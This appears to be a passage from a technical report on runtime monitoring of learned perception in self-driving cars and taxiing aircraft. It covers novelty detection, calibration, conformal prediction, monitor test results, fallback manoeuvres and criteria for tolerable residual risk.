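Some limits, such as a geofence, are easy to monitor. Conventional software can check a car's GPS position against a map of permitted roads, or the time against permitted hours.

Designers first have to turn weather terms such as "fog" into quantities. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a self-parking car. It divides fog into five classes by visibility, from more than 1,610 metres down to less than 60, and measures rain in centimetres per hour and light in lux. During operation, the software calculates a confidence score from the current values and evidence about the network and its data.

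They also used simulated drives to refine the limits automatically, with mixed results. For fast driving in heavy rain, one resulting rule puts fog values up to 2,615 inside the ODD and higher values outside. If these values are metres of visibility, as in the fog classes, the rule permits driving in poor visibility and forbids it in good visibility. An engineer can at least read such a rule and correct it.

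A monitor also depends on its measurements. The National Academies point out that an ODD detector using learned vision to check for fog will make its own errors. To train such a detector, developers have to collect examples of all the ways the system could leave its ODD.

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), relies on cameras, and a separate software monitor is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades their view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not recognise the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine. These cases show that the monitor can miss common conditions, but not how often it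 works, because investigators looked only at crashes. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise.

### Detecting novelty

A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, from which it calculates its answer. A simple novelty detector stores the features of the training images. It then measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest stored ones and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

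Another method uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then rebuild it. It should rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the original is unlike the training images.

Novelty detection is never perfect, because training does not reward a network for representing differences that do not help with its task. The National Academies call deep learning systems "lazy" for this reason. Suppose a network can separate all the vans and cars in its training data by height and length. It can then do its task without representing what pulls the vehicle. A horse-drawn carriage the size of a van could produce almost the same features as a van. If the features were identical, every novelty score calculated from them would also be identical, and no threshold could separate the carriage from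 the van.

Developers can train on more varied data so that the network represents more kinds of difference, but they cannot guarantee that these will include the ones that matter later. They can also withhold some known objects from training and measure how often the detector flags them. Koutsoukos describes a test of this kind in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. The researchers trained a detector on airport images of aeroplanes and ground vehicles, then presented people as the unknown class. When one novel and one familiar image were paired at random, the detector gave the novel image the higher score about 85 percent of the time. This measure is called the AUROC, and guessing would give 50 percent. The detector might do much better or worse with kinds of novelty other than people at an airport.

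### Calibrated confidence

When a distant shape is ambiguous, the car needs a usable probability that it is a pedestrian. The network's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right. Among 1,000 shapes that the network gives a 90 percent probability of being a pedestrian, about 900 should be pedestrians. Developers check this on separate data and adjust the probabilities where they are too high or too low.

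Calibration alone does not make a probability informative. If 30 percent of distant shapes are pedestrians, a network that gives every distant shape a 30 percent chance of being a pedestrian is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish the pedestrians from the other shapes.

Calibration also holds only for data like those used to perform it. Shapes scored as 90 percent likely to be pedestrians might be pedestrians nine times out of ten in a city centre, but only half the time on a road lined with posts. The National Academies note that calibration needs comparatively little data, provided the data closely match the conditions of use.

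A network's probabilities mainly reflect ambiguity in the signal. To estimate uncertainty caused by a lack of training data, developers can train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Neither method helps if every network misses an object, because there is no detection to assign a probability to.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's answer into a range or set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the truth. It works with any network, however opaque. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the developers will accept a chance *α* of being wrong:

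1. They collect *n* new examples with known distances, which played no part in training.
2. They calculate the network's error on each example and sort the errors by size.
3. They take the error in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and call it *q*.
4. In operation, the car reports a range from *q* below the network's estimate to *q* above it.

With 99 examples and *α* = 0.05, *k* is 95. If the 95th smallest error is two metres, the car reports its estimate plus or minus two metres. For a new example with input *X* and true answer *Y*, the reported range *C*(*X*) satisfies the coverage formula:

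P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*

The proof assumes only that the old examples and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order, a property called exchangeability. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 95. If it is, the range contains the true distance.

Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the developers collected all 99 examples in clear weather and the car is now in fog, the new error is likely to be among the largest. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the range of plus or minus two metres covers 95 percent of cases in clear weather:

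| Typical error | Range the car reports | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| As in clear weather | ± 2 m | 95% |
| Twice as large | ± 2 m | 67% |
| Three times as large | ± 2 m | 49% |

The range stays the same width, so the car's output doesn't show that the guarantee no longer holds. Statisticians can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to the examples that resemble the new conditions. But they need examples of the new conditions and must know how the mix of conditions has changed, and a car that enters unexpected fog has neither the examples nor that knowledge.

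Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average. If 10 percent of driving takes place at night, overall coverage could be 95 percent even if the range contained the truth in every daytime case but only half of the nighttime cases.

Koutsoukos applies the same idea to novelty detection. The detector calculates a strangeness score for each new image, then a p-value, which is the share of calibration images that score at least as high. If the detector raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.01 or less, it will give false alarms on about 1 percent of familiar images. The method doesn't guarantee how many novel images the detector will catch, since that depends on whether they score as strange.

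Successive video frames are also not exchangeable, because each one resembles the one before. A test that keeps combining their p-values as if they were independent will eventually raise an alarm even on familiar roads. Koutsoukos limits the problem by combining p-values from only a short window of frames, in which most of the differences between frames come from random noise.

### How well monitors have worked in tests

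*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. An ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. A novelty monitor looked for unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges in the image. The third monitor compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections. The researchers used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had never processed before, and it made a mistake on 20 percent of them. These rates follow from their results:

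| Monitor | All images rejected | Faulty images caught | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| Network's internal values | 11% | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 41% | 48% | 39% |

Rejecting 41 percent of the images at random would have caught about 41 percent of the faulty ones, so the combined monitors did only slightly better than chance. The position and image monitors barely helped predict errors. A designer may still want an aircraft to stay within its operational design domain, but leaving that domain was a poor predictor of this network's errors.

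The researchers then added artificial fog. The ODD required clear weather, but the ODD monitor had no weather data, so it could not detect the fog. In the thickest fog, the image monitor caught 96 percent of the network's mistakes, but it was in effect detecting the fog, so it also rejected 94 percent of the images that the network had handled correctly. The monitor of internal values caught only 27 percent of the mistakes. Under the heaviest image noise it caught 6 percent, because the noise disturbed the values it depended on.

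Some newer monitors try to predict mistakes directly. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained one to recognise when a lidar detector misses a road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead. It summarises the detector's internal values over four frames, covering a second and a half. The researchers tested it on 6,019 frames from real drives, of which 15 percent contained a miss:

| Frames with a miss that the monitor caught | False alarms on the other frames |
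|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | over 90% |

At the 95 percent setting, about 18 percent of the alarms would be real, hardly more than the share of frames with a miss. Using several frames helped, since a monitor limited to one frame gave 82 percent false alarms at that setting. The detector's own confidence did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss and also more that the detector finds with high confidence. Their test counts every missed road user in the corridor, including some who posed no danger, so the figures do not measure how well the monitor predicts accidents.

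*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports better results from a monitor trained on examples of success and failure. The monitor compares the internal features of a person detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. On familiar kinds of photograph, it predicted missed people with an AUROC of 93 percent. Three standard novelty detectors scored between 52 and 54 percent, close to chance, because most misses occurred in images that were not novel.

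The person detector found 64.3 percent of the people in the full set of familiar photographs. With the monitor set to reject 5 percent of the images the detector had handled correctly, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the remaining images. On photographs of bad weather, the same setting raised the figure only from 66.1 to 71.4 percent, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in the images the monitor accepted. The monitor was also less accurate on unfamiliar images, where its average AUROC fell to 80 percent.

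### Why most alarms are false

Departures from a system's limits are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is outside the limits, and a detector misses 5 percent of those frames and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest. In a million frames:

- 100 frames are outside the limits, and the detector flags 95 of them;
- 999,900 frames are inside the limits, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

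Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in a hundred. At ten frames a second, there would be a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The detector in this example is far more accurate than those Yatbaz and colleagues tested. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would make about 9 percent of the alarms real, and reducing it to 0.01 percent would make about half real.

Combining frames can help, because fog lasts much longer than a single frame. If errors were independent from frame to frame, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to one in a million and still catch 86 percent of real cases. But false alarms cluster in successive frames, as missed stop signs do, so the true improvement is smaller.

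Waiting for more evidence that a system is outside its limits delays the alarm. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats the problem as detecting when the statistical pattern of a sequence of prediction errors changes. Designers then have to balance the delay in detecting a real change against the average time between false alarms.

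### How the vehicle should respond

In the example above, there are 105 false alarms for every real one, so a car cannot make an emergency stop at each alarm. A response is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 105 times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false one. Easing off the accelerator may pass this test, but braking hard on a motorway probably will not.

The car should therefore start with mild actions that it can easily reverse, and respond more strongly as evidence accumulates. For an unidentified object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies recommend slowing down and moving closer, which may help the vision system recognise it. At night the car could also brighten its headlights. If the object is novel and looks capable of moving, the car should leave a very large margin around it.

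There is some evidence that people can tolerate mild false alarms. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA ended its investigation of unexpected slowing because the demonstrated hazard was low. Those cars had human drivers who could respond, so the finding may not apply to driverless cars.

A safety monitor can become a hazard if it triggers the wrong response. In SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system, the anomaly detector cancelled braking for people it flagged as unfamiliar, such as a construction worker. When a car is uncertain whether an object is a person, it should normally be more cautious, even though this means more needless braking.

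### Finding unknown limits across a fleet

Some limits appear only after many vehicles have been in service for a long time. Safety performance indicators measure whether the claims in a safety case remain true in operation. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that must not hit pedestrians. Its safety case might include the lesser claim that the car stays at least one metre away from them. Each time the car comes closer, it records a violation, even if nobody is hurt.

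Frequent violations by one car may mean its sensors are dirty or faulty, while frequent violations across the fleet may mean the design or the safety case is wrong. If the safety case allows one violation in 10,000 miles and the fleet drives two million miles a week, engineers would expect about 200 violations a week, give or take about 14. A week with 260 would be strong evidence of a problem, and engineers could investigate before a collision occurred.

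Violation counts for a single car are less clear. A car that drives 1,000 miles a week should have a violation about once in ten weeks. Three in one week would be suspicious, but in a fleet of 2,000 such cars, one car would have three by chance about once every three weeks. A sensible first response would be to clean and inspect the car's sensors.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for these indicators. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the vehicles stay in service. The model depends on plausible assumptions about repair, and the benefit comes only after a fault has appeared on the road.

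Indicators can miss the failures that matter most. If a car does not detect a pedestrian, it cannot record that it passed too close to her. Developers therefore need independent evidence, such as reviews of stored video or reports from other people. Records can also be incomplete. NHTSA found that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented consistent identification of crashes, and that this may have led to under-reporting.

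### When stopping is dangerous

Once a vehicle has good evidence that it is outside its limits, it needs somewhere safe to go. The choice of fallback depends on which abilities it still has:

| Fallback | What it requires | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Working brakes | Another vehicle may hit the car from behind |
| Pull onto the shoulder | Knowledge of the lane edge and nearby traffic | The car may hit someone on the way, or there may be no shoulder |
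| Drive slowly to an exit | Adequate perception for several minutes | The car remains in the conditions that caused the alarm |
| Hand over to a driver | An attentive driver and enough warning | The driver may not react in time |

Stopping in the lane requires the least perception, but it can be especially dangerous in the conditions that lead a car to stop. Suppose a car stops on a motorway in fog with 60 metres of visibility. A driver approaching at 100 km/h, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², needs about 97 metres to stop. That driver would hit the stationary car at about 82 km/h. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cases in which Teslas had come to a complete stop on freeways before the impacts. These cases illustrate the hazard of a stationary car on a fast road, whatever made it stop.

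Pulling over avoids this danger but depends on perception, which may be unreliable when the alarm sounds. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian was trying to pull over at the time. Handing over to a human depends on the driver knowing when to step in. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine Tesla crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they were responsible for taking over. The agency asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how soon it then alerts the driver, and how long after that it disengages.

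For conditions that worsen gradually, designers can use two boundaries, as in a geofence. If the ODD ends when visibility drops to 244 metres, the car could begin looking for an exit at 805 metres, while its perception still works well. It could also refuse to enter a tunnel or a long bridge without a shoulder when the weather is getting worse. A dust cloud or a camera failure can happen without warning, so the car could keep updating a stored short route to a safe stopping place, and follow it if it loses its view of the road. The stored route would be reliable for only a few seconds, because other vehicles could move into it.

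## Choosing conventional or learned technology, function by function

Designers can choose between conventional and learned technology separately for each function of a machine. An aircraft, for example, can use a neural network to find the runway centreline and conventional software to steer, brake and decide when to stop. An experimental taxiing system from Boeing illustrates this choice well because several research groups have tested different designs for the same task.

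### The aircraft and its hazard

The system steers an unmanned aircraft along a runway. A neural network called TaxiNet takes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates two numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A hand-written controller turns these into a steering angle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the rule for a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s:

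steering angle = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

Here *p* is the offset in metres and *θ* the heading error in degrees, both positive to the right. If the aircraft is two metres right of the line and points 5° to the right, the controller steers 3.7° left.

Engineers can check this rule, but its output depends on the network's estimates. Suppose the network always places the aircraft *b* metres too far to the right. The controller settles when the reported offset, *p* + *b*, is zero, where *p* is the true offset, so the aircraft follows a path *b* metres left of the line. Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel out from one image to the next.

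The main hazard is that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. The studies allow offsets ranging from 1.5 metres to 40 feet (12 metres) and use different versions of the network, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

Designers could choose among four designs:

| Design | Where it works | What makes it stop | Main costs | Can engineers explain its errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
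| Satellite navigation or ground equipment | Surveyed runways with a good signal or installed equipment | Loss of signal or accuracy | Surveys and equipment at each airfield | Usually |
| Network alone | Runways that resemble the training images | Nothing | Collecting data and retraining | Rarely |
| Network with a conventional monitor | Where both the network and the monitor work | An alarm, or loss of the monitor | Both systems and their integration | Those of the monitor |
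| Network as adviser to a pilot | Where the pilot can see the runway | The pilot | The pilot's time and, for an unmanned aircraft, a video link | Rarely, but the pilot may notice them |

### Satellite navigation or ground equipment

A satellite receiver and a runway map can replace the network entirely. Engineers can analyse the sources of position error, and shadows do not affect the receiver. But a receiver that may be wrong by three metres, the margin in the geofence example, cannot keep an aircraft within 1.5 metres of the line. Ground stations that broadcast corrections can improve its accuracy, but someone has to install and maintain them.

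Conventional technology also needs evidence that it works. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) include a navigation component such as GPS in their NASA design, but they do not treat its measurements as verified. If the signal fails halfway along the runway, the aircraft may have to stop there, in the path of landing aircraft.

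### The network alone

A camera needs no equipment on the ground, so this design could work at many more airfields. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an early version in more than 4,000 simulations with varied weather, times of day and starting positions. The aircraft started up to eight metres from the centreline and pointed up to 30° away from it. It had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and had to stay there until the 30-second run ended.

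The aircraft did this in only 55 percent of the runs, and it left the runway in 9 percent. It did badly in dim early-morning light, on clear afternoons when its shadow appeared in the image, and where a crossing runway interrupted the markings. When the researchers gave the controller the true position in place of the network's estimates, all the failures they retested disappeared, so the fault was in the network and not the controller.

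Retraining helped considerably:

| Version of the network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on varied images | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on images spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with emphasis on the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the intersection but worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, Fremont and colleagues continued training the second version with extra images of the intersection, and its success rate fell from 82 to 73 percent. The difficult starting positions make failures more common than in normal taxiing, but they consider a 14 percent failure rate clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system. They describe TaxiNet as a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

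He and Schumann looked for the boundaries of safe operation. Each simulated trip down the runway took about three minutes, so one simulator could run only 480 a day. Their software therefore used a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next test, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure.

In one study, a network trained only on images from 9 am did best around noon and then failed in the afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow appeared. The researchers proposed restricting the system to the hours between 9 am and 2:30 pm, less than a quarter of the day. Even that window may be too long, since they report that performance drops after 2 pm. An earlier paper, *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022), found the system satisfactory only until about 1 pm. The shadow's position also changes with the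 season and the direction of the runway, so checking for a shadow would be better than relying on a fixed time.

Dirt on the lens did no harm in many parts of the image, but a patch near the horizon or the front wheel could make the system fail. He and Schumann compared two networks and found that the one with better overall performance was more sensitive to dirt. They proposed switching to the less sensitive network when a conventional program detects dirt in one of the critical areas.

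The paper compares its analysis with 19 objectives from EASA's guidance, which cover the intended operation, safety assessment, data, training and risk reduction, and concludes that the analysis can help with most of them. The analysis provides useful evidence about operating limits and gaps in the training data. However, one objective is to provide quantified guarantees about performance on new inputs, and a map of simulated successes does not provide such a guarantee for a real runway.

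Explanations of individual outputs do not fill this gap. *VeriX* (2022) identified the pixels that mattered most to a small taxiing network and found them mainly on the centreline, as one would hope. Such explanations can help developers find mistakes, but they do not predict what the network will do when a new kind of shadow falls across the line. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, accepts that technical explanations help with debugging but finds it unclear how they contribute to assurance.

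### The network with a conventional monitor

In the Collins Aerospace demonstration that Cofer describes, the preferred monitor estimated the aircraft's offset from the centreline by adding up GPS velocity readings. If GPS was unavailable or less accurate, a conventional vision program detected the centreline by its edges and pattern. The vision program's estimates also corrected the GPS monitor. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration, took over if both were unavailable.

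The corrections matter because small errors accumulate. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s adds three metres to the position error in a minute. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² adds 18 metres in the same time, so inertial sensors can replace the other monitors only briefly.

The team used formal specifications to generate the software that selects a monitor and chooses whether to continue, slow down or halt, with proofs that the software meets them. The monitors kept the aircraft safe in the afternoon test with a network trained only on morning images, and again in a noon test with a network trained only on afternoon images. These tests show that the design can work but do not give a failure rate.

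A monitor that measures the offset by GPS can be much less accurate than the network that steers, because it only has to keep the aircraft on the pavement. Suppose the pavement ends eight metres from the centreline and the GPS position may be wrong by up to three metres. The aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, points at most 10° away from the runway's direction, takes one second to respond and brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 11.25 metres before stopping and moves about two metres sideways, so the monitor must order a halt when the measured offset reaches three metres (8 − 3 − 2). The network is still useful because it can keep the aircraft much closer to the line than that.

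This reduces availability, since the aircraft has to stop when no monitor is working. A monitor that uses only the camera does not depend on navigation signals, but it is harder to assure. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes one based on an "assurance measure", which is the probability, given the evidence available during operation, that the system has a required property. Here, the property is that the aircraft is within two metres of the centreline.

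The model divides the possible offsets into nine ranges and calculates a probability for each from the previous position, the network's estimates, the current image and the output of a detector for unusual images. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven ranges within two metres, and it was about 95 percent in one test. The model also predicts the next two seconds, because the aircraft would take about that long to leave the runway after passing the two-metre limit.

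The claim fails when the model gives at least a 30 percent chance that the aircraft is beyond two metres. The researchers and their industrial partner used engineering judgement to set this threshold, balancing the risk of leaving the runway against stopping too often. The system converted the assurance measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

Asaadi and colleagues compared the model with the network in simulated conditions that neither had encountered before. The last two rows are for a network with different training data:

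| Conditions | Offsets beyond 2 m that the network recognised | Offsets beyond 2 m that the model recognised | Model's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 2% |
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 20% |

In the overcast midday test, the network almost never detected that the aircraft was too far from the line. The model nearly always did, but it also raised a false alarm in a fifth of the cases where the aircraft was close enough.

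However, this monitor is also learned, because it interprets each image with 280 decision trees that the researchers trained on simulated runway images. Dirt or a shadow could mislead both the trees and the network, because they use the same camera. The probabilities are therefore evidence about safety only if the model remains valid in the conditions where the network fails. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach also needs assurance.

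Another possible monitor checks the network's internal values. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) tested such a check on 11,108 images in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. If an image failed, the system would take another, and it would abort after a set number of failures. The check passed 82 percent of the images. The network placed the aircraft in the correct one of five zones across the taxiway in 66 percent of the images that passed, compared with 62 percent of all images.

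The improvement was also modest near the edge. When the aircraft was in the leftmost zone, the network placed it in the centre in 38 percent of the images, and in 32 percent of those that passed the check. The researchers calculated that the check made leaving the taxiway less likely, but they assumed that the mix of images in operation would match the test data.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) account for some of the uncertainty in such data by estimating a range for each of the network's error rates. They then block any action that might be too dangerous under at least one combination of rates within those ranges. This gives a guarantee over a limited number of steps, but only if the true rates stay within the ranges. A shadow absent from the data could push the true rates outside them. Wider ranges would protect against more such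 changes but also block more useful actions.

### The network as adviser to a pilot

In this design, a pilot steers while the network displays the estimated offset or gives a warning. The pilot can recognise a shadow and ignore a bad estimate. Regulators have started with this kind of use. EASA's Level 1 covers AI that assists people, while its higher levels cover AI that collaborates with people and machines that are more autonomous, according to AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021).

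An unmanned aircraft would lose autonomy because it would need a remote pilot and a reliable video link, which would reduce the savings from automation. The pilot may also come to rely on the display, especially if it is nearly always right. A rare error could then have much the same effect as if the network were steering the aircraft.

A pilot who only supervises has a different task from one who steers. Boeing (2025) describes tests at a NASA facility in which the pilots aboard a Cessna were largely hands off while engineers sent digital commands from a trailer. If a pilot needs 1.5 seconds to react and a remote link adds half a second, the two seconds in Asaadi and colleagues' example have passed before the aircraft begins to respond. A supervisor would therefore need an earlier warning or a slower aircraft.

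### Questions that decide the choice

The severity of a failure determines how strong the evidence has to be. Aviation assigns software to levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that developers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance processes only up to level C, and only for selected applications. A network that steers an aircraft is therefore easier to justify at low speed, where an error might put the aircraft on the grass, than at take-off speed.

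Designers should also ask whether a conventional solution exists. Goodloe recommends focusing on systems with an "actionable specification", one precise enough for engineers to test or monitor. Recognising a pedestrian in an image has no such specification and no effective conventional alternative. Centreline tracking is easier to specify. Nobody can define every image of a centreline, but "stay within eight metres" is a precise requirement, and other sensors can check compliance.

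Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce efficiently. Aircraft collision avoidance is an extreme case, because a conventional calculation can produce a table of the best manoeuvre for each situation. Christensen and colleagues explain that even a greatly reduced table for one such system exceeds two gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can store most of the table in compressed form. Engineers then check the network's answers against every entry and keep a small table of corrections for those it gets wrong.

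In two simplified collision avoidance systems, the networks reproduced at least 97 percent of the original table's entries, and the corrections handled the rest, so the result matched the table at every listed point. It took up almost a thousand times less space than the table in one system and more than ten times less in the other. Engineers can verify these answers against the table without explaining how the network works, although the comparison does not cover situations between the listed points. A runway camera has no equivalent table, because nobody can list every image it might capture.

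A check is useful only if there is time to act on its result. In the GPS example, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s moves about two metres sideways before it stops. At 10 m/s, it would travel 35 metres before stopping and move about six metres sideways. Adding the three-metre position error gives about nine metres, which is more than the eight available, so the monitor could not guarantee safety even if the measured offset were zero. Taxiing more slowly could therefore improve safety more than using a better network.

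Finally, designers have to compare the learned component with what would happen without it. If satellite guidance works at only some airfields, then without a network people will have to steer at the others, and they make mistakes too. A network could also help the aircraft leave the runway, instead of stopping on it, if the satellite signal fails. Rejecting the network because its errors are hard to explain might therefore leave a greater danger, even if that danger is easier to explain.

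### A comparison with numbers

Suppose designers have to choose between satellite guidance and a network, and that all accidents are equally serious. The rates here are invented. Satellite guidance is equally likely to cause 8 or 12 accidents per million taxi runs. The network has a 90 percent chance of causing only 2 and a 10 percent chance of having an undiscovered weakness that will cause 40. A monitor would prevent 90 percent of the network's accidents in either case, but its needless stops would cause one additional accident per million runs.

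| Design | Lower possible rate | Higher possible rate | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite guidance | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Network alone | 2 | 40 | 5.8 |
| Network with monitor | 1.2 | 5 | 1.6 |

The network alone has a lower expected rate (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8) than satellite guidance, but it could turn out to be several times worse.

Supporters of the dependability perspective would object mainly that nobody understands the network well enough to justify the 10 percent or to rule out a rate above 40. They would therefore choose satellite guidance over the network alone. They might accept the network with a conventional monitor, since the accident rate would stay below the 10 per million runs expected for satellite guidance unless the network alone would cause more than 90 (0.1 × 90 + 1 = 10). To give the network no assurance credit at all, they would need a monitor that prevents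 far more than 90 percent of accidents.

Supporters of the trustworthiness perspective would try to find the weakness. They might test the network with more shadows, damaged markings and runway intersections, and retrain it where necessary. If this reduced the chance of a serious weakness from 10 to 2 percent, the expected rate would fall to about 2.8. They could then approve the network for the conditions the tests covered, and might still add a monitor.

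People who judge systems by their operating record would want a supervised trial. If the true rate is 2 accidents per million runs, the network has an 82 percent chance of completing 100,000 representative runs without an accident, but only a 1.8 percent chance if the rate is 40. By Bayes' theorem, an accident-free trial would therefore reduce the probability of the higher rate from 10 to about 0.25 percent. The expected number of accidents during the trial is 0.58, compared with 1.0 for satellite guidance. Runs made only in the morning would not provide the same assurance about afternoon shadows.

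Expected accident rates alone cannot determine whether a one-in-ten chance of 40 accidents per million is tolerable. They also depend on how many runs the alternative can handle. If satellite guidance works for only 60 percent of runs, and pilots steering the rest have 20 accidents per million, the conventional option has an expected rate of 14 per million (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20). The network alone would then have the lower expected rate unless its chance of a serious weakness exceeded about 32 percent. If satellite guidance worked everywhere, that threshold would be 21 percent.

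## How much residual risk is tolerable

Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have applied all their safety measures. No machine that drives among people can reduce it to zero, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable. The answer depends on the estimated accident rate, how reliable that estimate is, what people compare the machine with, and who is in danger.

### The criteria and their reasons

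Aviation sets a fixed limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours for each failure condition that could destroy an airliner, and no single failure may cause such a condition. Regulators derived this limit from experience. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million hours, and roughly a tenth of these resulted from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and allowed each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. Designers can work towards a fixed limit from the start, but it doesn't reflect the machine's benefits or the cost of making it safer.

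In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It uses two limits for a person's chance of dying from the hazard in any one year:

- Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, the risk is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.
- Below 1 in a million, the regulator normally asks for no further reduction.
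- Between the limits, the operator must adopt every further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

The reasoning is that people may have to accept some risk in return for an industry's benefits, but nobody should have to accept too much, and operators should remove any risk they can remove cheaply.

American roads would exceed the limit for the public, with about 40,000 deaths a year in a population of about 340 million, or roughly 1.2 in 10,000. The limit is meant for industrial hazards, and drivers have some control over the risk they take. But if robotaxis replaced all human drivers and were only as safe as them, they would impose a risk that British regulators would not normally let a factory impose on its neighbours.

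French railways require a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one, a principle called *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). Passengers already accept the existing risk, and each improvement raises the standard for the next system. Because the principle compares overall safety, designers may allow more risk in one part of the system if they remove at least as much elsewhere.

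German engineers developed a criterion that does not require an existing system for comparison. It is based on minimum endogenous mortality, the lowest death rate from natural causes in any age group. The European railway standard puts this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year, for children aged 5 to 15. A new technology should not noticeably increase it. The standard assumes that a person encounters about 20 technical systems, so each may add at most 1 death in 100,000 people a year. This limit protects every individual, including those who gain nothing from the technology. However, the number 20 is a convention, and child mortality in Germany has fallen to roughly half the standard's figure.

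A positive risk balance means that a new system causes less harm overall than the one it replaces. In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition for licensing driverless cars. This condition is stricter than the French principle, which accepts an equal level of risk.

Car industry standards require the absence of unreasonable risk. As Nolte and colleagues explain, under ISO 26262 residual risk is judged acceptable or not by society's valid moral concepts. The standard sets no numerical limit, so each developer has to decide how much risk is acceptable for its own vehicles. Waymo's release criteria include the predicted rate of collisions, performance in simulated emergencies, compliance with traffic rules, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, but the company has not published the thresholds.

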